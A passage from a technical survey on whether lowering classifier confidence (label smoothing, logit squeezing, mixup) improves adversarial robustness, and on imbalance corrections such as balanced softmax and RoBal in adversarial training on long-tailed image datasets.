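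The Lipschitz bound also limits how confident a wrong answer can be. If the network classified the clean image correctly, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can give a wrong class a lead of at most $L\epsilon$ over the true class. An unusually small gap between the top two logits can therefore indicate an attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built detectors on this principle in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They used local estimates of $L$ because they consider the computable bounds for standard networks vacuous. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, one detector caught at least 99% of the attacks but also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training cut that share to 32.2%.

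## Whether lowering confidence makes a classifier harder to attack

Temperature scaling lowers confidence after training and leaves every input margin unchanged. Lowering confidence during training could change the margins, because the network learns different weights. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups reported that training methods that lower confidence also protect networks against attack. These methods would be an attractive replacement for adversarial training, which takes several times as long. The experiments all used datasets with classes of equal or similar size.

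### Ways to train a less confident network

*Label smoothing* lowers the target probability of the true class and shares the difference among all classes. With $C$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ for the true class and $\alpha/C$ for each of the others. (Label-aware smoothing, described earlier, uses a different factor for each class.) Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the resulting loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the gaps between logits:

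$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -\log p_y + \frac{\alpha}{C} \sum_{i \neq y} (z_y - z_i)$$

As with label-aware smoothing, the ideal gap between the true class's logit and each of the others is finite. It equals $\log(C/\alpha - C + 1)$. For ten classes, the gap is 4.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$ (a confidence of 0.91) and 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.9$ (a confidence of 0.19).

A network that learned its targets perfectly would predict the same class with and without smoothing. If an image belongs to class $i$ with probability $P_i$, the average target for that class is $(1-\alpha)P_i + \alpha/C$, so the most probable class keeps the highest target. Real networks learn from a limited number of images, and smoothing can change the decision boundary between them, but the formula gives no reason to expect the boundary to move away from the images.

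*Logit squeezing* adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the overall size of the logits. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced it along with *logit pairing*, which penalises differences between the logits of two images.

*Focal loss*, a variant of cross-entropy, is $-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$. With $\gamma = 2$, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01. As with cross-entropy, no finite gap between logits minimizes focal loss, but its gradient shrinks sooner as the gap widens. The experiments discussed below did not include attacks on networks trained with focal loss.

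Mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images and their labels, also lowers confidence. Because it changes the images as well as the labels, any effect it has on robustness might not come from the lower confidence.

### The ratio of logit gap to slope

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, gave a reason why smaller logits might help. They estimate the smallest perturbation that turns class $y$ into class $j$ as

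$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

This estimate is the ratio of logit margin to slope from the previous section, with the gradient at the image used in place of $L$. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of test images would survive a single-step attack at 8/255, and 56.2% did.

Adversarial training made the logit gaps smaller, but it reduced the slopes much more, so the ratio of gap to slope rose. Shafahi and colleagues therefore asked whether reducing the logit gaps directly would also reduce the slopes.

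Lowering confidence did not by itself make the classifiers harder to attack. Three networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with label smoothing factors of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95. All three classified over 99% of clean images correctly, but their accuracy fell to 0% under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In the plots, label smoothing made the slopes smaller, but the logit gaps shrank at least as much. Logit squeezing alone also left an accuracy of 0% under attack.

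Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images changed the result. On MNIST, noise alone gave about 11% accuracy under PGD. Combining it with a smoothing factor of 0.2 raised accuracy to 76.8%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise appeared to beat adversarial training. The network classified 90.5% of clean images correctly and 52.3% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for an adversarially trained network from earlier work.

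That advantage depended on the attack. With 1,000 steps instead of 20, PGD reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 40.9%, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that it was then less robust than the adversarially trained network. A network with label smoothing and the same amount of noise had 53.9% accuracy when PGD followed the cross-entropy loss and 40.7% when it followed the logit margin. The 13-point difference suggests that the cross-entropy attack was missing adversarial examples.

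On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network's accuracy fell from 37.1% under seven steps of PGD to 26.0% under 200 steps. It was still more accurate than an adversarially trained network, which reached 16.5% under 200 steps. However, that network had been trained with only two steps of PGD, a much weaker attack than the usual seven to ten.

### How much survived stronger attacks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already tested logit squeezing with noise much more severely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained networks using Kannan and colleagues' recipe, searched for the step size and number of steps that made PGD most effective, and repeated the attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

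| Dataset | Training | Usual PGD (%) | Longer PGD, larger steps (%) | The same with many restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing and noise | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing and noise | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the squeezed network looked considerably more robust than the adversarially trained one under the usual attack, but it was less robust under the strongest attack, which used 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on MNIST. These CIFAR-10 tests allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit, so even the adversarially trained network retained little accuracy.

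Kannan and colleagues had described logit pairing on clean images alone as competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. The method's accuracy also fell in tests by Mosbach and colleagues, from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST.

An attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients doesn't always expose such a defence. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Run once per image, it left the squeezed MNIST network with an accuracy of 54.1%, far above its true accuracy under attack. Their plots of the loss around individual images show many local peaks where an attack could get stuck before reaching an adversarial example, which is why starting points mattered so much.

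Shafahi and colleagues saw no such peaks around their squeezed CIFAR-10 network, but they plotted only eight images, each along two random directions. In their tests, nine restarts of the 20-step attack lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%. Their networks had more layers, stronger squeezing and more noise than those that Mosbach and colleagues attacked, so the drop to 1.7% doesn't directly apply to them. Some of the remaining 40.9% accuracy may reflect real robustness, and the noise may have contributed to it.

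Label smoothing without noise has a clearer record. Fu and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9 and attacked it at 8/255 in several ways:

| Attack | Label smoothing (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| Single step | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| MultiTargeted: a different wrong class at each restart | 25.0 | 50.3 |
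| Automatic step size, cross-entropy loss (from AutoAttack) | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| ODI: 20 starting points chosen to produce varied logits | 0.15 | 49.1 |

Twenty attack steps did less damage than one, which is a warning sign because a working attack should do more damage with more steps. The best choice of starting points removed almost all of the apparent robustness. The adversarially trained network scored about 2 points lower under the strongest attack than under PGD.

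Fu and colleagues also tested the smoothed network on adversarial images made for a normally trained network. It classified only 8.2% of them correctly, compared with 85.2% for the adversarially trained network. Those images were within the perturbation limit, but PGD on the smoothed network had failed to find them or similar ones.

Label smoothing gave marked protection against PGD only at smoothing factors above 0.3, and the protection peaked at 0.9. At 0.9, the target for the true class is 0.19, so a network that matched its targets would be about 19% confident but right 95% of the time. Such a network is extremely underconfident, not better calibrated. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues and Raina and colleagues, who rescaled logits and found that very low confidence also made attacks fail, even though no decision boundary moved.

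Raising confidence can also affect the attacks. Negative label smoothing raises confidence by setting the target for the true class above one. According to *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), this can affect measured robustness even more than ordinary smoothing does. That comparison used single-step and multi-step gradient attacks and an attack that changes a single pixel. A change in accuracy under such attacks may again reflect how well they work on the network rather than where its decision boundary lies.

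### A case for real gains from smoothing

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, argue that label smoothing improves the decision boundary. They tested four versions, which differ in how they distribute the probability taken from the true class. One version gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit, and another gives it all to the wrong class with the highest logit. Every version did better than ordinary training against four attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

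Some of these gains were small in absolute terms. The best version of a small CIFAR-10 network classified 16% of images correctly under a single-step attack with a perturbation limit of about 13/255, compared with 10% for random guessing. Goibert and Dohmatob add in a footnote that they ran too few iterations of their strongest attack on two of the larger networks, and that more iterations would have defeated both networks.

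Their theoretical example avoids the problem of weak attacks, because the worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula. It has two equally common classes whose features are independent and normally distributed, with means $\pm\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$. For clean data the best weights are proportional to $\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$. Under an attack of size $\epsilon$, the best weights are

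$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j| - \epsilon,\, 0)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

so a robust classifier ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than the attack. In their simulation, smoothing shifted weight towards the features with large means and improved accuracy under attack.

However, smoothing cannot produce this shift if the training set is large enough and training converges. For a given weight vector $w$, the logit margin is normally distributed with mean $\sum_j w_j\mu_j$ and variance $\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the margin, with or without smoothing, so for any given mean the average loss is lowest when the variance is smallest. The weights that achieve this are proportional to $\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$ whatever the smoothing factor. Smoothing changes only the length of the weight vector, which is equivalent to changing the temperature. The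 shift in the simulation therefore probably came from a limited sample or incomplete training. Real networks face both, so the shift could still matter for them, but it isn't a general property of smoothed labels.

### Mixup and small attacks

Zhang and Cisse (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* and reported that it increased robustness to adversarial examples. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) later gave a possible reason. Expanding the mixup loss to second order gives the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on how steeply the network's output changes with the image, so mixup acts directly on that slope.

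For a linear two-class classifier that gets every training image right, they prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under an attack of size

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{mix}} = R \, c \; \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

Training that lowers the first loss therefore also limits the second. Here $c$ is a lower bound on the typical size of a pixel value, $\lambda$ is the share of the first image in a blend (drawn from a slightly modified distribution), and $R$ is the smallest absolute cosine between the weight vector and any training image. If all blending proportions are equally likely, the last factor is 1/3. With $c = 0.5$, the attack size is about 0.017, or 4/255, when $R = 0.1$, and 0.4/255 when $R = 0.01$. A single training image nearly at right angles to the weight vector is enough to make $R$ this small, though the proof also gives each image its own, larger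 attack size.

They extend the argument to networks with ReLU units, but claim protection only against small attacks, which in practice are mostly single-step. Their example on SVHN also uses a single-step attack. They leave to later work whether mixup helps against larger attacks with many steps, perhaps in combination with adversarial training. Label smoothing also did well against single-step attacks, so the mixup results don't yet show a gain that would hold up under the tests used by Mosbach and colleagues or Fu and colleagues.

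### Soft labels inside adversarial training

When a network already trains on attacked images, soft labels can only add to the robustness that this training provides. Adversarial training also tends to overfit, as Yue and colleagues saw on long-tailed data, so if soft labels raise robust accuracy slightly in this setting, they may be doing so by reducing overfitting. Comparing networks trained with and without soft labels, each at its best epoch, would help separate this effect from that of lower confidence.

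Lowering confidence doesn't always make a classifier harder to attack. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues added unlabeled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and used another classifier to label them. They smoothed these labels because some were bound to be wrong. Robust accuracy fell, but the drop had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing. The original CIFAR-10 images kept their hard labels, so this experiment doesn't show what smoothing every label would do.

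Mosbach and colleagues tested a related penalty, adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were attacked, but lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were. Without ordinary adversarial training, accuracy with the penalty was 10.7%. They caution that the gains might come from a distorted loss surface. If the gains are real, lower confidence is not the obvious explanation, since the method trains on attacked images and directly discourages the network from reacting to the perturbation.

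### Easily attacked images and miscalibration

Conversely, vulnerability to attack could also lead to poor calibration. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between the two within single networks. They trained one network each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used an attack to estimate the smallest change to each test image that alters the network's prediction. They then sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal-sized groups and measured calibration in each.

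Confidence and accuracy both rose with distance from the decision boundary, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the closest images and almost vanished for the most distant ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, since its most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated.

These groups don't depend on the true labels, so they avoid the hindsight problem of grouping by true class. But the pattern is a correlation, and vulnerability may not be its cause. Networks make more errors near the decision boundary. If confidence varies less than accuracy, as it does in overconfident networks, any ranking that predicts errors will show the largest gap between confidence and accuracy where errors are most common.

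Qin and colleagues then used the ranking in training. They divided the training images into ten groups by ease of attack and gave each group its own smoothing factor. After each epoch, they compared confidence with accuracy in the matching group of validation images and changed the target probability for the true class by

$$q_{\mathrm{new}} = q_{\mathrm{old}} - \eta\,(\mathrm{confidence} - \mathrm{accuracy})$$

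where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If a group is 90% confident and 80% accurate, its target falls by $0.1\eta$, and the network learns to be less confident on images of that kind. These are the calibration errors they measured on clean test images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing, fixed factor | 1.07 | 2.76 |
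| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups by ease of attack | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 |

Using ten groups instead of one halved the error on CIFAR-10, but the improvement on CIFAR-100 was only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. The advantage was clearer on CIFAR-10 test images corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions, where the average ECE was 6.4% with ten groups, 9.6% with one and 16.7% with ordinary training.

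This experiment intervened on the labels rather than on robustness, so it shows that ease of attack helps identify where a network needs lower confidence, but not that making the network harder to attack would improve its calibration. The main results don't include robust accuracy, and the table has no ranking by another measure of difficulty, which might have worked equally well. Temperature scaling, which cannot affect vulnerability, removed two thirds of the calibration error on CIFAR-10.

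### The confidence of robust networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, with a normally trained network of the same design. The robust networks were less confident on average, on both clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, their mean ECE on clean images was 0.19, against 0.67 for the normal networks.

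The second figure is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of ECE. A network that is right on 95% of clean images can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average, since confidence cannot exceed one. Qin and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.49% for ordinary training on the same dataset. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE so that each gap can be raised to a power before averaging, and a high power brings the result close to the largest gap in any bin. This may explain the figure, but either way the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

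Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, where every classifier looks overconfident. A network can lower this average by being less confident about everything, including its correct answers. They conclude that robust networks are consistently less overconfident in this sense but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

A plausible reason for the lower confidence is that adversarial training minimises cross-entropy on attacked images, many of which the network gets wrong. Shafahi and colleagues point out that smaller logit gaps reduce the loss when the network is often wrong. The network learns a level of confidence suited to attacked images and may carry it over to clean images, which it classifies correctly more often.

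Lower confidence would then be a by-product of adversarial training, not the source of its robustness. The comparison of pairs can't show whether this is true, because it is observational and the networks in a pair could differ in more than adversarial training. For example, some of the robust networks were trained on extra data, and none of the normal ones were.

### Rejecting attacked images

Lowering confidence can be useful even if it doesn't move the decision boundary, because a system can decline to answer when confidence is below a threshold. Grabinski and colleagues tested normal and robust networks. Under PGD, the normal networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right, so a threshold would tend to reject correct predictions before wrong ones, while the robust networks' confidence helped to identify errors. On clean images, and under an attack that makes random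 changes without using gradients, confidence was about equally useful for identifying errors in both kinds of network.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele train a network specifically for rejection. Their method teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on attacked images while remaining confident on clean ones, whereas standard adversarial training teaches it to assign attacked images to their true class. Although they trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately, the method improved robustness, measured with rejection, against larger perturbations and against attacks that limit the change in other ways. Accuracy was also better than with standard adversarial training.

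When a classifier can reject low-confidence predictions, an attack counts as successful only if it produces a wrong answer that is not rejected. Suppose a network misclassifies 80 of 100 attacked images, and a confidence threshold rejects 75 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. Only 5 wrong answers remain, so by this standard the attack succeeds on 5% of the images. But the network's robust accuracy without rejection is still 20%, and it now gives no answer for 80 images. That may be acceptable if a person can check the rejected images, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working has succeeded.

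The attacker must now also make the wrong answer confident enough to pass the threshold. A standard attack does not try to increase confidence once the prediction is wrong, so it can make the defence look better than it is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele therefore adapted seven attacks to maximise confidence, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted the worst result for each image.

The word "calibrated" in the method's name refers to confidence under attack. Qin and colleagues also measured the method's standard ECE on clean images. It was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, worse than the 6.11% with ordinary training.

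### From balanced to long-tailed data

On balanced data, there is little evidence that lower confidence by itself makes a classifier harder to attack. The gains from label smoothing alone disappeared under strong attacks, and logit squeezing kept a sizeable gain in only one set of experiments, where the network also trained on noisy images. Adversarial training does produce less confident networks, but the change in slope explains their robustness better than the change in confidence.

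The long-tailed studies discussed so far include little work of this kind. Zhong et al. and Islam et al. smoothed labels on long-tailed data and measured calibration, but did not report attacks on those networks. In the closest match, Wu et al. rescaled logits on CIFAR-10-LT and found no real gain in robustness.

The argument that label smoothing changes no predictions if the classifier learns the smoothed labels perfectly also holds when classes differ in size, as long as the smoothing factor is the same for every class. Rejecting low-confidence predictions is less likely to work the same way. Zhu and colleagues suspect that even correct predictions of rare classes have low confidence. If so, a threshold strict enough to stop attacks would also reject many correct predictions of those classes.

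The correlation that Qin and colleagues found would also need a more careful test, because tail images may both lie closer to the boundary and be harder to classify for lack of examples. Comparing head and tail images at the same distance from the boundary would show whether class size affects calibration beyond what distance explains.

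## What correcting class imbalance does to confidence and robustness

Correcting for class imbalance moves the decision boundary, whereas dividing all logits by one number does not. A network trained on long-tailed data learns a class offset of $\log \pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training data, and most corrections try to remove this offset during or after training. On a balanced test set, removing it should make head predictions less confident and tail predictions more confident. It should also make tail images harder to attack and head images easier to attack.

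### Balanced softmax

Most methods for adversarial training on long-tailed data build on balanced softmax, as Zhang and colleagues note. During training, this loss multiplies each exponentiated logit by the number of training images $n_i$ in the class:

$$p_i^{\mathrm{train}} = \frac{n_i \exp(z_i)}{\sum_j n_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Training minimises $-\log p_y^{\mathrm{train}}$, where $y$ is the true class. At test time, the network leaves out the counts and applies the ordinary softmax to the same logits.

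To see why this removes the offset, suppose the network learns the training probabilities exactly. Then $n_i \exp(z_i)$ is proportional to $\pi_i \, p(x \mid i)$. Since $n_i$ is proportional to $\pi_i$, the two cancel, which leaves

$$z_i = \log p(x \mid i) + \text{constant}$$

Balanced softmax includes the class counts in its training loss, so the logits don't need to encode class frequencies. If the training set has 100 head images for every tail image, an image that is equally likely under both classes should still get equal logits. The head class then has a probability of 100/101 in training and 0.5 at test time, which are the correct values for the imbalanced training set and a balanced test set.

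Balanced softmax also changes how large a logit gap each class needs. To reach a training probability of 0.9, a tail image needs a logit for its own class 6.8 above that of the head class. A head image reaches 0.9 even when its own class's logit is 2.4 below that of the tail class. At test time, these gaps give the true class a probability of 0.999 for the tail image and 0.08 for the head image. The loss therefore pushes the network much harder to separate tail images than head images.

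The loss still reaches zero only at an infinite gap, so the general tendency towards overconfidence remains.

A common variant raises the counts to a power $\tau$. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy, and $\tau = 1$ gives the formula above. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT, Yue and colleagues found the highest robust accuracy at $\tau = 1$, the value that follows from the derivation. The choice of $\tau$ mattered less on CIFAR-100-LT.

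### Imbalance corrections inside adversarial training

Wu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with fifteen alternatives, most of them corrections borrowed from work on clean accuracy. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. Their AutoAttack figures come from two of its four attacks, because the other two found hardly any further errors. A selection of their results follows, with the last column calculated from the natural accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack:

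| Correction | Natural accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 55 |
| Resampling throughout training | 58.6 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 59 |
| Larger loss weights for rare classes | 64.3 | 34.5 | 29.0 | 55 |
| Balanced softmax | 74.5 | 32.5 | 30.6 | 59 |
| Last layer retrained for one epoch with resampling | 70.9 | 29.8 | 28.6 | 60 |
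| Offset subtracted after training | 74.3 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 59 |
| Last-layer weights normalised after training | 72.7 | 36.6 | 29.8 | 59 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural accuracy is easy to raise. Balanced softmax and subtracting the offset from a trained network each added 12 points, and the subtraction takes almost no computation. Resampling, which draws images so that every class appears equally often, lowered both natural and robust accuracy when used throughout training. At an imbalance ratio of 50, it shows the network each image of the smallest class 50 times as often as each image of the largest, which encourages memorising. Limiting resampling to one epoch and to the last layer avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

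They also warn that some gains in robust accuracy are fake. Normalising the last-layer weights appeared to add 7 points under PGD but added less than 2 under AutoAttack. Normalisation changes the size of the logits, as does the rescaling by class size described earlier, and PGD is sensitive to logit size.

They also conclude that boundary error limits progress. Balanced softmax raised natural accuracy by 12.1 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4, and the attack overturned 59% of correct answers, up from 55%.

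Adversarial training uses a loss twice, once to find the perturbation and once to update the weights, so a correction for class imbalance can be applied in either step or both. Wu and colleagues tested these options with balanced softmax in a separate set of runs with a larger batch size. Natural accuracy was 62.3% without it, 64.1% when only the attack used it, 71.3% when only the weight update used it and 73.0% when both did. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose less, from 26.8% to 27.3%, 27.8% and 28.3% in the same order. Most of the benefit thus comes from using balanced softmax in the weight update.

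### RoBal: angles and margins

Wu and colleagues' own method, RoBal, combines balanced softmax with a different last layer. In an ordinary network, the logit of class $i$ is the product of a weight vector $W_i$ and the image's feature vector $f$, plus an offset $b_i$:

$$z_i = \|W_i\| \, \|f\| \cos\theta_i + b_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. Wu and colleagues observed that head classes tend to have longer weight vectors, which favours these classes. They also found that successful attacks tended to lengthen the feature vector more than failed ones did.

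Feature length can affect the prediction whenever the classes have different offsets. Suppose an image gives the head class a product of 5 and the tail class a product of 4, and a correction subtracts 2 from the head logit, so the network predicts the tail class by 4 to 3. If an attack makes the feature vector 2.5 times as long without changing its direction, the logits become 10.5 for head and 10 for tail, and the network predicts the head class. Correcting only the offset therefore leaves the network open to this kind of attack.

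RoBal removes both lengths by using the *cosine classifier*, whose logits are $s\cos\theta_i$ with a fixed scale $s$. During training it also requires the true class $y$ to beat each other class $i$ by a margin:

$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,s(\cos\theta_i - \cos\theta_y + m_{yi})}\Bigr)$$

$$m_{yi} = m_0 + \frac{1}{s}\Bigl[\tau_b\,(\log n_i - \log n_y) + \tau_m\,(\log n_y - \log n_{\min})\Bigr]$$

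The term with $\tau_b$ is balanced softmax written as a margin. It is negative when the true class is larger than the class it is paired with, and Wu and colleagues worried that this would make the network learn head classes poorly. The term with $\tau_m$ compensates by giving larger classes a larger margin. The constant $m_0$ applies to every pair.

With typical settings for CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50 ($s = 10$, $\tau_b = 1.5$, $\tau_m = 0.3$, $m_0 = 0.1$), an image of the smallest class has a margin of 0.69 against the largest class. An image of the largest class has a margin of −0.37 against the smallest, which would be −0.49 without the compensating term. RoBal can instead train with the same margin for all classes and subtract a multiple of $\log \pi_i$ from the logits after training. With $m_0 = 0.1$, that subtraction raised natural accuracy from 63.2% to 75.5% and accuracy under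 AutoAttack from 29.1% to 31.2%.

The last component, taken from a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, penalizes differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. The complete method reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images and 32.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 62.3% and 28.2% for plain adversarial training.

On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, RoBal and TRADES were equally robust (18.7%), but RoBal was more accurate on clean images (50.4% against 43.7%). On CIFAR-10-LT at the same ratio, RoBal beat plain adversarial training by 3.4 points under AutoAttack but by only 1.8 points on clean images. TRADES without any imbalance correction also gained 1.8 points under AutoAttack, so part of RoBal's gain on mildly imbalanced data may have little to do with imbalance.

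### Which parts of RoBal matter

Yue and colleagues added RoBal's components to adversarial training one at a time, keeping RoBal's own training settings. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50:

| Training | Natural accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.9 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 21 |
| + balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 70.2 | 31.9 | 29.5 | 21 |
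| + cosine classifier | 72.0 | 34.7 | 28.4 | 22 |
| + TRADES penalty | 69.3 | 34.9 | 28.6 | 39 |
| + class-aware margin (full RoBal) | 70.3 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 39 |

Balanced softmax alone matched the full method under AutoAttack and took about half the time. The cosine classifier raised accuracy under PGD by almost 3 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 1 point. It also increased boundary error from 40.7 to 43.6 points, although Wu and colleagues had chosen it to reduce this error. On CIFAR-100-LT, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.4% to 13.1%.

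Li and colleagues had argued that RoBal's robustness comes mainly from gradient masking, since an attacker can defeat RoBal by multiplying the logits by a constant while searching for the perturbation. Yue and colleagues' results support only part of this claim. RoBal loses its advantage over AT-BSL when the attack is AutoAttack instead of PGD, but it remains more robust than plain adversarial training.

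The scale $s$ helps explain the masking. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a scale the confidence of a ten-class network cannot exceed $e/(e + 9e^{-1})$, or 45%. With $s = 10$, it can come very close to 100%. The scale works like a temperature, and Wu and colleagues showed in their rescaling experiment that PGD is weaker when the logits are too small.

The best-known result for AT-BSL is an improvement of 6.66 points over RoBal under AutoAttack, with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT. The final version also uses AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of changes such as shifts, rotations and colour shifts to the training images. Yue and colleagues' tables make it possible to split the improvement into steps:

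| Version | AutoAttack (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 30.49 | |
| AT-BSL with RoBal's settings | 30.21 | −0.28 |
| AT-BSL with new settings | 32.80 | +2.59 |
| AT-BSL with new settings and AutoAugment | 37.15 | +4.35 |

The new settings include ten attack steps during training instead of five, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and more epochs. Both methods use balanced softmax, so none of the 6.66 points comes from a better correction for imbalance. But compared with plain adversarial training under the new settings, balanced softmax added 5.7 points without AutoAugment and 5.5 points with it.

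Augmentation helped partly by limiting overfitting. AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 32.8% at its best epoch to 26.5% at the last one without augmentation, but only from 37.2% to 35.1% with it. Augmentation also raised accuracy at the best epoch, and Yue and colleagues contrast this gain with earlier findings that augmentation alone does not improve robustness on balanced data.

They attribute the improvement to more varied training images. They tested this with RandAugment, which picks at random from 14 types of image change. When they used each type alone, only contrast raised robustness, and three others clearly lowered it. Yet adding those three to the other eleven raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.1% to 34.2%.

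The same experiments roughly test whether softer labels were responsible. Mixup and CutMix, which blend the labels of two images, raised AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 32.9% and 32.8%, respectively. Cutout, which removes part of an image and keeps its label, raised it to 33.4%, AutoAugment to 33.7% and RandAugment to 34.2%. The three largest gains came from methods that leave the target probability at one. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 0.5 points, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

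### Correcting the attacks, the schedule or the teacher

Li and colleagues' method, REAT, tries to correct the adversarial images that the network sees in training. They had found that a network trained on long-tailed data assigns most attacked images to head classes, and they want these errors spread more evenly. After each epoch they count how many attacked images the network assigned to each class. For a class with $N_i$ training images and a count of $a_i$, they compute an effective number

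$$E_i = \frac{1-\beta_i^{\,a_i}}{1-\beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{N_i - 1}{N_i}$$

and multiply the loss used to generate attacks by a weight proportional to $1/E_i$. The effective number grows more slowly than the count, because each additional image is more likely to repeat what the earlier ones showed. For a head class with 5,000 training images and a count of 5,000, it is 3,161. For a tail class with 100 training images and a count of 20, it is 18, so the tail class gets a weight about 174 times as large.

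It isn't obvious why this weighting should work. In the published formula, the weight multiplies an image's whole loss. A positive weight doesn't change the sign of the gradient, which is all that PGD with a limit on each pixel uses. Yet Li and colleagues report that the method, combined with losses for long-tailed data, increased the number of attacked images assigned to tail classes fivefold. Those losses, or implementation details missing from the formula, may explain the result.

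REAT also adds a penalty that pushes the features of tail images away from those of other classes. This is meant to enlarge the region of feature space that tail classes occupy. Li and colleagues report 67.33% natural accuracy and 32.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 1.25 and 0.94 points higher than RoBal's.

TAET, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes the training schedule. According to Zhang and colleagues, it starts with a stabilising stage and then switches to adversarial training that aims to equalise the classes. Its premise is that balanced softmax still performs poorly on the smallest classes and is prone to overfitting.

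Cho and colleagues add a teacher to AT-BSL. They train the teacher on a balanced subset of the data and use its predictions to guide a second network, which learns from the long-tailed data. The teacher's training set does not favour head classes, but it is limited. Balancing CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50 only by discarding images would leave 1,000 images, so a larger balanced set has to repeat images from rare classes.

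Zhao and colleagues' method, CGRm, bases its correction on which classes the network mistakes for which. This suits their finding that the network often mistakes attacked tail images for head classes, a pattern that a single weight per class cannot represent.

### What tail classes gain and head classes lose

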